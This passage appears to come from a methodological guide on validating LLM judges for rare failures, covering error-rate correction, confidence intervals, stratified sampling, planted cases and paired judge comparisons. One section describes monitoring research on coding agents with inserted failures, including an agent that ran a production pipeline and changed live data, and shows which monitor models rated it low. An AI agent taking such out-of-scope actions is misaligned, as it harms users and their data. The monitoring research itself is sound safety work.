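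This makes the estimate less variable but can bias it if a true error rate lies outside its range. On a dataset of toxic comments, the mean squared error (which counts both bias and variance) was up to about 9% lower than with prediction-powered inference. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to 23%. On a dataset of unsafe responses, the grouped version reduced it by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. Both versions still need labelled failures.

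Their analysis also shows that errors in the false-alarm rate matter most when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 5%, a one-point error in the false-alarm rate biases the estimate as much as a 19-point error in recall. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is similarly sensitive. If judge A's false-alarm rate were estimated at 2.05% instead of 1.05%, the corrected failure rate would fall from 5% to slightly below zero.

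### Whether error rates carry over between models

Measuring a judge's error rates on one model's responses and using them to correct the results for another would save a lot of labelling. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is actually correct. They recognise that length or style may also affect the verdict, and suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long responses.

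*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the assumption on multiple-choice questions answered by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the reference labels. The table treats wrong answers as the class to detect.

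| Subject and judge | Recall, Gemma 3 | Recall, Qwen 2.5 | False alarms, Gemma 3 | False alarms, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 34.8% | 39.5% | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 43.5% | 55.3% | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 63.7% | 79.6% | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 76.4% | 75.2% | 12.2% | 8.1% |

Testing two judges on four subjects gave eight comparisons between the models. Recall differed clearly in only one, with Mistral Large as the judge on engineering. The false-alarm rate differed clearly in three, including both biology comparisons. The samples were too small to rule out moderate differences in the rest.

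In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, showed it trailing by 12.7 points. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with the error rates measured on Qwen, Gemma 3 appeared to trail by 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49. The judge had rejected some of Gemma 3's correct answers, and the correction counted most of these as wrong. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was then too wide to show which model was better, running from 64 points behind to 53 ahead for Gemma 3. Prediction-powered inference, with human-label equivalents for both models, put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

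The bias from borrowed error rates follows from Fiedler's algebra. With unsafe responses as the positive class, it is:

bias = [true rate × change in recall + (1 − true rate) × change in false-alarm rate] ÷ J of the judge on the first model

Suppose an evaluator measures judge B's error rates on one model and uses them to correct the reported rate for another, whose true unsafe rate is 5%. If recall on the second model is 60% instead of 90%, the corrected rate will be about 3.2%. If recall stays the same but the false-alarm rate rises by two points, it will be about 7.2%. A two-point rise in the false-alarm rate can therefore distort the corrected rate more than a 30-point drop in recall.

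Recall can change by much more than 30 points, though. In Li's study of coding agents, GPT-6 Sol's recall was 98% on one agent's failed fixes and 31% on another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that judges' accuracy varied with the model that wrote the responses, but it can't show how recall varied, because people labelled only responses that another judge had flagged.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to share error rates, but sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. On maths, the difference in J for Mistral Large was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 about nine points behind when the models were almost tied. For a rare class, the evaluator should compare recall and the false-alarm rate separately, not just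 J, which requires human labels for every model being evaluated.

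## Collecting and labelling enough rare cases

Recall is the share of rare items that the judge catches, so its uncertainty depends on how many rare items people have labelled, not on the size of the whole sample. A validation set of 10,000 responses with ten unsafe ones gives no more precise an estimate of a judge's recall than a set of 100 with ten.

### How many rare items are enough

The table shows the 95% interval for a judge that catches 80% of the rare items in a sample, and roughly how many random responses people would have to label to find that many rare items.

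| Rare items caught | 95% interval for recall | Labels needed at 5% prevalence | Labels needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 20 of 25 | 61% to 91% | 500 | 2,500 |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% | 8,000 | 40,000 |

These are Wilson intervals, which the statistician Edwin Wilson introduced in 1927. A Wilson interval contains every true recall *r* for which the observed recall lies within 1.96 standard errors of *r*. The standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), where *n* is the number of rare items. For 8 of 10, the interval starts at 49%, because a true recall of 49% has a standard error of 15.8 points and the observed 80% is 1.96 standard errors above it.

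The more familiar interval takes its standard error from the observed recall instead. For 8 of 10 it runs from 55% to an impossible 105%, and for 10 of 10 it has no width. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared several methods on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also contained it too rarely. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones did well. The Clopper-Pearson interval is more cautious. For judge A's 10 of 50 it runs from 10% to 34%, compared with 11% to 33% for the Wilson interval.

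All these methods assume that the rare items are independent. Reynolds's study violated this assumption because three models answered each test item. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for such clusters also produces intervals that are too narrow in small samples.

Real validations often have very few rare items. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge labelled all 105 responses in one sample "faithful" and missed the three that people considered inaccurate. It still agreed with people on 97% of the sample, as would any judge that always answered "faithful". But three items are too few to show that the judge can't detect inaccurate responses, because the confidence interval for a detection rate of 0 out of 3 runs from 0% to 56%.

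*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels, and the accompanying software reports no statistics for smaller samples. For recall, it would make sense to apply a similar minimum to the rare items alone. A sample of 200 easily meets Arawjo's minimum, but at 1% prevalence it would contain about two rare items.

### When the count is zero

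A judge that catches every rare item in a sample may still miss some in use. If it misses a share *m* of all rare items, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/n, so an evaluator who sees no misses can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

With 30 rare items and no misses, recall is probably at least 90%. Showing that it is at least 99% would take 300 rare items with no misses. At 1% prevalence, finding that many would require labelling about 30,000 random items.

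The rule also applies when people find no rare items. If none of 300 random responses is unsafe, up to 1% of the model's responses could still be. The rule is too rough for very small samples. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 45% for five responses.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, showed that five safe responses to a prompt are weak evidence that a model will always respond to it safely. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B each of the 5,694 prompts in the safety benchmark AIRBench five times. For 4,923 prompts, the judge flagged none of the responses. They then collected 150 new responses per prompt, and the judge flagged at least one for 790 of those 4,923. Some of the 790 may be false alarms, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 would flag at least one of 150 responses for about 14% of prompts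 that only produce safe responses.

### Checking only the flagged responses

Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 responses, and people who read those 200 find that 120 are unsafe. The judge's precision is 60%, but its recall also depends on how many unsafe responses are among the 9,800 it passed. Recall is 100% if there are none and 20% if there are 480.

A judge can therefore look excellent when people review only its positive verdicts. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a judge to decide whether security findings matched known vulnerabilities. The researchers checked every match the judge accepted and found only one mistake. Two people also labelled a random sample of 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions. In that small sample, the judge had wrongly rejected two matches.

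Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when patients with a positive test result are more likely to have the definitive examination that confirms or rules out the disease. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

| | Scan abnormal | Scan normal |
|---|---:|---:|
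| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found cancer | 50 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling up to all patients gives about 67 cancers with an abnormal scan and 50 with a normal one, so the scan's recall is only 57%.

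*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had verification bias.

Something similar may have happened in Broadwater and Broadwater's check of their judge. One person labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and the judge's recall on this sample was 76%. The judge had flagged 90 of the 200 responses, or 45%. In the main experiment it flagged only 7.5% of Qwen's responses and 0.6% of those from the other model, Gemma, so flagged responses were far more common in the sample. If the 110 unflagged responses were typical of all unflagged ones, the judge's recall in the experiment would be only about 14%. If they were unusually difficult cases, it would be higher. The recall estimate therefore depends on how people choose the unflagged responses as well as how they label them.

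### Sampling the responses the judge passed

The remedy is to divide the responses into groups, or strata, and label a random sample from each. In the example, people have already labelled all 200 flagged responses and found 120 unsafe ones. Suppose they also label 500 of the 9,800 passed responses, chosen at random, and find four unsafe ones. That is 0.8%, which implies about 78 missed responses among the 9,800:

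recall ≈ 120 ÷ (120 + 78) ≈ 60%

The estimate is rough because it depends on four responses, and finding one more or one fewer would change it noticeably. The Wilson interval for 4 of 500 is 0.3% to 2.0%, or about 31 to 200 missed responses, so recall could be from about 38% to 80%.

| Unsafe responses found among the 500 | Estimated missed responses | Estimated recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
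| 1 | 20 | 86% |
| 2 | 39 | 75% |
| 4 | 78 | 60% |
| 5 | 98 | 55% |
| 8 | 157 | 43% |

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studied this method for legal searches, where lawyers must find nearly all the relevant documents in a large collection. The recall estimate tends to be too high when relevant documents are scarce and samples are small. In one example, the true recall was 25%, but the average estimate was 31%.

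Webber also points out that people who check their own system have an incentive to sample less, because a small sample may contain no misses and so make recall look higher. If the evaluator in the example had labelled only 100 passed responses, they would have had a 45% chance of finding no unsafe ones and estimating recall at 100%. Reporting an interval removes much of this incentive, because the interval widens as the sample shrinks. Webber recommends a Bayesian interval, computed by simulating plausible numbers of relevant documents in each stratum and calculating recall for each simulation.

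Most of the labelling budget should go to the passed responses. If 2,000 of them were labelled instead of 500, and the same share were unsafe, the range for recall would narrow to about 49% to 71%. Labelling all 200 flagged responses gives the exact precision but does less to narrow the recall estimate. A random sample of 700 responses would contain about 14 unsafe ones and give a recall range of roughly 33% to 79%, not much wider than the range from labelling 200 flagged and 500 passed responses.

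Dividing the passed responses further, for example by the judge's score, gives larger gains. Suppose 800 of the 9,800 scored just below the cut-off and contain 60 of the 78 missed responses. Labelling 250 of those 800 and 250 of the other 9,000 would reduce the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 38 to 27. Without the division, the evaluator would need nearly twice as many labels to reach the same standard error.

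Other information can also identify strata likely to contain more rare cases. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to predict which prompts would fail, using only the results of the first five attempts. Of the apparently safe Qwen prompts, 16% later produced a flagged response, compared with 41% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. The evaluator still needs to label a random sample from the other nine tenths, because they accounted for about three quarters of the later failures.

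Combining several judges' flags does not remove the need for these labels either. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared four ways of screening 1,131 records for a literature review. All four left out 209 records, so nobody retrieved their full texts. A later model run selected 13 of the 209, and after rereading their titles and abstracts, the researchers decided that two should have gone forward.

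### Enriched samples and reweighting

A sample with extra rare items is called an enriched sample. Before using its results to describe the judge's performance on the whole collection, the evaluator has to reweight them so that each label counts in proportion to the number of responses it represents. In the example above, each flagged response represents only itself, while each labelled response that the judge passed represents 9,800/500, or 19.6 responses.

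| | Raw sample of 700 | Reweighted to 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| Recall | 96.8% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

Agreement rises because most responses in the collection are easy and safe. Recall falls because each missed response in the sample represents about 20 in the collection. Precision stays the same because the strata follow the judge's own labels, as *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) explains for a similar design.

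*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how people ask chatbots for personal judgements and decisions. A model judge assigned each prompt to one of eight roles, such as "decision-maker" or "editor", or labelled it "not applicable". About 64% of prompts were not applicable, so the researchers sampled up to 30 prompts from each of the nine labels, 219 in all. The judge agreed with one annotator on 75% of this sample and with the other on 72%. Reweighting the sample to match how often each label occurred in the full set of prompts raised these figures to 89% and 78%.

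Those reweighted figures depend heavily on 30 prompts. The annotator with 89% agreement accepted 28 of the 30 sampled "not applicable" labels, and the other accepted 24. Because those 30 prompts represent 64% of the collection, that four-label difference accounts for almost 9 of the 11 percentage points between the two annotators' agreement rates.

Recall is even more sensitive. One annotator put 45 sampled prompts in the "strategist" role, and the judge gave 25 of them (56%) the same label. Of the 20 it missed, the judge had labelled four "not applicable", and each of those four represents about eleven times as many prompts as the average sampled prompt from the other groups. Recall in the whole collection could therefore be well below 56%. For "deliberator", recall against the same annotator was 100%, but that figure is based on a single prompt and its interval runs from 21% to 100%.

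Cheng and colleagues also had one annotator check another 100 "not applicable" labels, and 98 were right. They note that this result is not recall. Recall can be estimated from it, though, if the size of each group is known. If 2% of the "not applicable" prompts belonged to one of the eight roles, the judge would have recognised about 96% of all the prompts that belonged to those roles. With the less favourable result of 24 out of 30, the estimate would be 72%. An annotator who sees only prompts with the same label may come to expect that label, so it is safer to mix prompts from all the groups.

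An enriched sample can also include too few of the responses where a judge's misses would be found. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, sampled responses by the judge's label because a random sample would have been mostly refusals. The sample included 100 responses that the judge had labelled full or partial compliance, but only 40 that it had labelled refusals or non-responsive. This makes it good for finding false alarms on compliance but weak for finding misses, which would be among the 40.

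Reweighting makes less difference when the sample already resembles the whole collection. In *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study that classified news about political pressure on the US central bank, reweighting raised agreement only from 78.8% to 81%.

### Planted cases

When too few rare cases occur naturally, evaluators can create them. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) took real coding sessions and used a model to insert a failure into each, such as an exposed password, an unauthorised deletion or a security flaw. A filter removed implausible results, including sessions in which a tool returned an answer the agent had never requested, leaving 2,904 sessions.

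Sixteen models then rated the severity of the failures from 1 to 10. The researchers told each model which kind of failure to look for, but not what they had inserted, where it was or how serious they meant it to be. Apollo reports how closely the ratings matched reference scores. It doesn't report recall, but an evaluator could calculate it by choosing the lowest rating that counts as a detection.

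In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both rated the failure 7, so they would catch it with a cut-off of 7. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 both rated it 5 and would miss it. Sonnet 4.6 would also miss it, because it identified the violation but rated it 2.

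The reference scores came from a separate group of models that knew which failure had been inserted. Apollo's researchers agreed with this group in 99 of the 100 cases they reviewed. They acknowledge that the test is partly circular, because a judge can score well by sharing the other models' biases. Very severe failures were hard to insert plausibly, and only 45 sessions had a severity of 10. If a judge caught 36 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would be 66% to 89%.

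Planted failures may be easier to spot than natural ones. An edit can leave inconsistencies, and a model asked to insert a typical failure may choose one that other models readily recognise. Planted failures also cover only the types the evaluator thought of. Ghafouri, for instance, planted eight types of clinical fault, but all nine errors in unmodified runs were of one type.

One way to check for this problem is to test the judge on some natural cases too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) combines a benchmark of planted omissions in AI-written clinical notes with 87 notes in which a panel had confirmed natural omissions. The detection method flagged 45 of the 87, or 52%. In 34 of those 45, it named a fact that appeared to match one the panel had found missing. The natural and planted results aren't directly comparable, so they don't show how much easier the planted omissions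 were.

Material without a planted error may still contain a natural one. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims and counted a flag as a false alarm if the answer had avoided the planted claim. When people reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms, they found none that was clearly a mistake by the judge, and in 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error. By the rule of three, genuine false alarms probably make up less than 12% of such flags. Evaluators who plant errors should therefore have people read some of the unaltered items before counting flags on them as mistakes.

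People should also read some of the planted items. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test set in which a length limit had cut off one model's texts. Statistical checks on the overall results did not reveal the problem, and the researchers found it only by reading the items.

Planted cases are most useful for testing whether a judge can recognise a kind of failure that hasn't yet appeared naturally. Their results belong in a separate row of the validation report, because recall on planted cases may not match recall in use.

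### When the human labels are wrong

Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are truly unsafe. People find 45 of them and mislabel 19 of the 950 safe responses as unsafe. They have then labelled 64 responses unsafe, and a perfect judge flags only 45 of those, so its apparent recall is 70%.

A weaker judge can score higher by making the same mistakes as people. The second judge in the table catches 42 of the 45 unsafe responses that people found and also flags 15 of the 19 safe ones that they mislabelled as unsafe.

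| | Perfect judge | Judge that shares human errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| True recall | 50 of 50 (100%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| True precision | 50 of 50 (100%) | 42 of 57 (74%) |
| Apparent recall | 45 of 64 (70%) | 57 of 64 (89%) |
| Apparent agreement | 97.6% | 99.3% |

People and model judges may make the same errors, since the same superficial features can mislead both. This is more likely if people see the judge's label before choosing their own, or if the developer trained the judge on similar human labels.

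When recall is measured against human labels, a perfect judge's recall equals the precision of those labels. A judge can score higher only by repeating some of the annotators' errors. The precision of the labels, like that of a judge, falls as the class gets rarer. If the annotators' error rates stayed the same, it would be 92% at 20% prevalence but only 31% at 1%.

Labelling errors are particularly harmful among the responses the judge passed. In the two-stratum example, people found four unsafe responses in a sample of 500. If they had also mislabelled 2% of the safe ones, they would have recorded about ten more misses, and estimated recall would have fallen from 60% to 30%. It is therefore worth having a second person check every apparent miss in this group. That person should also relabel some of the responses that people called safe, because otherwise the check can only remove misses.

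*The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity when a test can be compared only with a standard that may itself be wrong. "Positive agreement" would also be a more accurate name for most recall figures that researchers report for model judges.

### Relabelling without favouring the judge

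If people recheck only the responses on which the judge and the first annotators disagree, the errors they share remain in the reference. The judge that shares human errors disagrees with the reference on seven responses, of which three are unsafe ones it missed and four are safe ones that people mislabelled as unsafe. If a reviewer labels all seven correctly, the reference will contain 60 responses labelled "unsafe", and the judge will have flagged 57 of them. Its apparent recall will rise from 89% to 95%, further from the true 84%.

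Medical researchers call this practice discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, notes that it gives biased estimates and that experts typically advise against it.

A better check includes a random sample of the agreements. For *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two model judges labelled whether AI tutors gave in to students' mistaken views. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and 100 on which they agreed, and changed 10 of the 100 from "pass" to "sycophancy". Correcting only those 10 would leave similar errors in the unreviewed agreements, so the evaluator should use the sample to estimate how many there are.

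The reviewers should also work blind, without seeing the judge's label, the original human label or the reason the item was selected. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a judge called JEV with GPT-6 Astra. From a subset of 990 items, reviewers relabelled every item that at least one judge had apparently got wrong, as well as a control sample that both had got right. They did not see the benchmark's labels. On JudgeBench, they sided with GPT-6 on 57 of the 69 disagreements and with JEV on one, which is good evidence that the difference between the judges was not just due to faulty labels.

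Reviews provide weaker evidence when the reviewers can see the judge's label. For *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations, annotators saw the judge's label and explanation and decided whether the label was acceptable. They accepted many labels that they had not chosen themselves. The researchers rightly warn that the result doesn't measure agreement independently, since a persuasive explanation can make a doubtful label seem reasonable.

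In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), the reference labels depended partly on the models being evaluated. Two people separately reviewed disputed cases of hallucination (unsupported statements by a model), then saw the models' predictions and discussed the cases. If they still disagreed, the final label was the majority of five votes, one each from the two reviewers, the original dataset and the two models. Any resulting improvement in the models' accuracy is hard to interpret because their own votes helped produce it.

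### Responses with several defensible labels

A judge and an annotator can disagree without either being wrong, because the instructions sometimes allow more than one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of asking for labels. In forced choice, raters give each item one label. With response sets, they select every label they consider reasonable, so a rater can say that a comment could be either toxic or not toxic.

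When raters must pick a single label, two who agree about which labels are reasonable may still choose differently in doubtful cases. A cautious person might choose "toxic" whenever both labels seem defensible, while a model judge chooses "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that these forced choices alone can't show which labels a rater considers reasonable unless the instructions specify how to choose when more than one is.

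This can greatly change the size of a rare class. Suppose people call 5% of responses unsafe, but would also accept "unsafe" as a reasonable label for 5% of the responses they called safe. Then 9.75% of responses would be at least arguably unsafe, almost twice as many.

Comparing response sets instead of forced choices can change which judge an evaluator chooses. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when they compared forced choices, but Mistral Small ranked first when they compared response sets. Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with the human decisions than Mistral's were.

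However, the researchers had response sets only from the models, so they tried a range of assumptions about how often people would accept a second label. The rankings show what could go wrong but not how often it does, and the experiments did not focus on rare classes.

The simplest solution is to give raters a "maybe" option and explain when to use it. If that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking for response sets. For an existing dataset of forced choices, they suggest collecting both forced choices and response sets for a small subset. In their experiments, 100 of these paired ratings worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. If only forced choices are available, they recommend comparing the full distribution of human ratings with the judge's instead of reducing each to a single label.

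For a rare class, the evaluator can report recall separately for clear and arguable cases. If a judge catches 34 of 35 clearly unsafe responses and 6 of 15 arguable ones, its overall recall is 80%. A judge that catches 28 of the clear cases and 12 of the arguable ones also has 80% recall, but its result is much more worrying because it misses seven clearly unsafe responses instead of one.

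## How to compare judges of different capability on a rare class

The judges in Bin Safi's and Reynolds's studies differed in size, developer and training at once, so neither study can show how much better a stronger judge does on a rare class. To test this, researchers would need to vary these factors one at a time where possible. They would also need to find rare items without favouring any judge, and to distinguish a judge that recognises more of those items from one that flags more items overall.

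### Choosing the judges

The evaluator should state in advance what "stronger" means. It could mean more parameters within one family of models, a larger reasoning budget for a single model, or a higher score on a general benchmark. The measure has to come from outside the test, because if judges are ranked by their accuracy on the test items, the stronger judges will do better by definition. Developers often don't publish a model's size, so a benchmark score may be the only measure available. Benchmark scores are a rough measure, since the rankings of Norman and colleagues' judges changed by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another.

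Comparing judges within one model family is not enough. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested Qwen3 judges ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. On LLMBar, which uses deliberately misleading comparisons, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8%, with most of the gain between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On PandaLM, a broader set, it fell from 77.9% to 76.9%. The paper also compared four successive MiniMax releases. Neighbouring releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the paired comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because a developer can change a model's data, training method and size between releases.

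A reasonable minimum is to test three sizes from each of two model families, with and without reasoning, which makes 12 judges. Testing each model both ways matters because Bin Safi's small judges answered in one word, while several of the judges that did better reasoned first.

### What has to stay the same

Every judge should receive the same items, rubric, evidence and list of labels, and reply in the same format. The evaluator should also hold the sampling temperature constant, since it controls how random a model's output is. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran three models through 168,000 trials of a factual task and found that temperature changed both how well they told right answers from wrong ones and how cautiously they responded.

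The software that reads the judges' replies can also affect the result. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But the software recorded any first reply it could not read as a vote for answer A and did not save the replies, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. Evaluators should therefore save the raw replies.

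A shared prompt may suit one model better than another. To check for this, the evaluator can repeat the comparison, giving each judge whichever of, say, five prompts works best for it on items outside the test.

### Finding rare items without favouring a judge

If the rare items all came from one judge's flags, that judge would have perfect recall on them and no other judge could beat it. Human annotators should instead label every item that at least one judge flagged, plus a random sample of the items that none flagged. They should not know which judge flagged what.

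Researchers who study search engines call this pooling. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) pooled the documents that 11 search systems returned. They then treated the documents that only one family of systems had found as if nobody had assessed them, and counted them as irrelevant. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order across four datasets. A judge that joined a test late would be misranked in the same way, so people need to label its new flags before anyone calculates its recall.

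The random sample covers the items that every judge missed. Suppose people label a whole collection and find 60 unsafe responses. A weaker judge catches 30 of them and a stronger one catches 42.

| | Stronger judge caught | Stronger judge missed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weaker judge caught | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Weaker judge missed | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 42 | 18 | 60 |

Recall is 50% for the weaker judge and 70% for the stronger one. If people had labelled only the responses that at least one judge flagged, they would have found 45 unsafe ones, and recall would have appeared to be 67% and 93%. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes the same error in cancer screening, where cases that both tests miss can go uncounted.

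The ratio between the two judges is still correct, because 42 is 1.4 times 30 whichever total the evaluator divides by. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) explains that screening trials often rely on this ratio to compare two tests, since only people who test positive have the definitive examination.

In a large collection, people would label only a sample of the unflagged items and weight the results, as in any stratified sample. If a judge flags a third of the collection, they may also need to sample its flagged items, since labelling them all could use up the budget.

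### Better discrimination or readier flagging

Suppose a small judge has a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, while a larger one has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Nearly all of the larger judge's advantage in recall and Youden's J could come from a lower threshold for flagging.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these two things. It assumes that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence and that the judge flags the item if the evidence exceeds a threshold. The measure d-prime is the distance between the average evidence from rare items and from ordinary ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold, with higher values for a more reluctant judge. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas:

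d-prime = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84.

| | Small judge | Larger judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 50% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 10% |
| Youden's J | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| d-prime | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| Criterion | 1.03 | 0.22 |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 20% | 7% |

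The two judges discriminate almost equally well. If the larger judge's threshold were raised until it flagged only 2% of ordinary items, the formula predicts that it would catch about 53% of the rare ones, only three percentage points more than the small judge. The two thresholds differ in precision, so the better choice depends on the use.

Ghafouri's clinical judges make a good test case because they include two sizes from each of two model families. Calculated from the published rates, d-prime rises from about 2.3 for Qwen3 8B to 2.9 for Qwen3 32B. For gpt-oss, it is about 2.9 for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger, although the larger model's recall was 25 points higher. An evaluator might have concluded from gpt-oss alone that larger judges flag more readily, or from Qwen3 alone that they are better at telling the rare class from the rest.

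These values are rough, because d-prime is very sensitive to small changes in a low false-alarm rate. The smaller gpt-oss model's rate was 1%, and if it had been 2%, its d-prime would have been 2.6. A rate of zero makes d-prime infinite, so analysts usually add half a case to each count.

The theory also fits language models only approximately. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested prompt changes meant to shift a model's bias, which should have moved the criterion and left d-prime unchanged. In the 14 comparisons where the criterion had room to move both ways, it shifted reliably every time, but d-prime also shifted reliably in three. Across all 72 comparisons, d-prime changed by an average of 0.14, so a gap of 0.07, as in the table, is too small to show that one judge is better. The experiment also shows that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt, so a judge that seems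 reluctant under one prompt may not be under another.

If the judges give scores, the evaluator can use a more direct method that doesn't assume normal curves. The evaluator uses separate items to choose a cut-off for each judge that gives them all the same false-alarm rate, then compares their recall on the test items.

### A paired comparison on 60 rare items

In the example with 60 unsafe responses, the Wilson interval for recall runs from 38% to 62% for the weaker judge and from 57% to 80% for the stronger. The intervals overlap, but that isn't enough to conclude that the judges could be equally good, because separate intervals don't account for both judges having labelled the same responses.

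McNemar's test uses that fact. The 27 responses that both judges caught and the 15 that both missed reveal nothing about which judge has the higher recall, which leaves 18 that only one of them caught. If the judges were equally good, each of the 18 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of three or fewer heads in 18 tosses is

(1 + 18 + 153 + 816) ÷ 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.0038

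Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.008, which is strong evidence that the stronger judge has higher recall. The estimated gain is 20 points, with an approximate 95% interval of 7 to 33.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against this exact version because it is too cautious. At a nominal 5% level, its false positive rate was barely above 3%, even with 100 pairs. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result (here 0.003) and gives about 0.004. Its false positive rate did not exceed 5% in any of their 9,595 scenarios.

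No version of the test can make up for a tiny sample. If one judge catches eight of ten rare items and the other catches only five of those eight, the exact p-value is 0.25. For the p-value to fall below 0.05, the judges must differ on at least six items, and if they differ on exactly six, the same judge must be right on all of them.

The evaluator should run the same test on the ordinary items to compare false alarms. If the weaker judge flags 2% of them and the stronger judge flags about 6%, their d-primes are equal, and the significant gain in recall may come entirely from the stronger judge's lower threshold for flagging.

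With 12 judges there are 66 possible pairs, and some will differ by chance. It helps to choose a few comparisons in advance, such as each size against the next one up, and then apply a correction. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* made 18 comparisons and used Holm's method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/18, or 0.0028, the next below 0.05/17, and so on. Only two of the 18 differences remained significant, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. The p-value of 0.008 in the example would not have been significant if it had been the smallest of 18.

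### Related items and noisy effects

McNemar's test treats the 60 responses as independent. Suppose they are three models' responses to each of 20 prompts, and each judge is either right on all three responses to a prompt or wrong on all three. The 18 responses that only one judge gets right then come from just six prompts, and the stronger judge is right on five of them. Counting prompts instead of responses raises the exact p-value from 0.008 to 0.22.

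Real data usually fall between these extremes. The evaluator can account for the overlap with a cluster bootstrap, which draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each drawn prompt along with every judge's labels, and recalculates the difference in recall. Repeating this 10,000 times gives an interval for the difference. Reynolds used this method with 18 test items and warns that the intervals tend to be too narrow with so few clusters.

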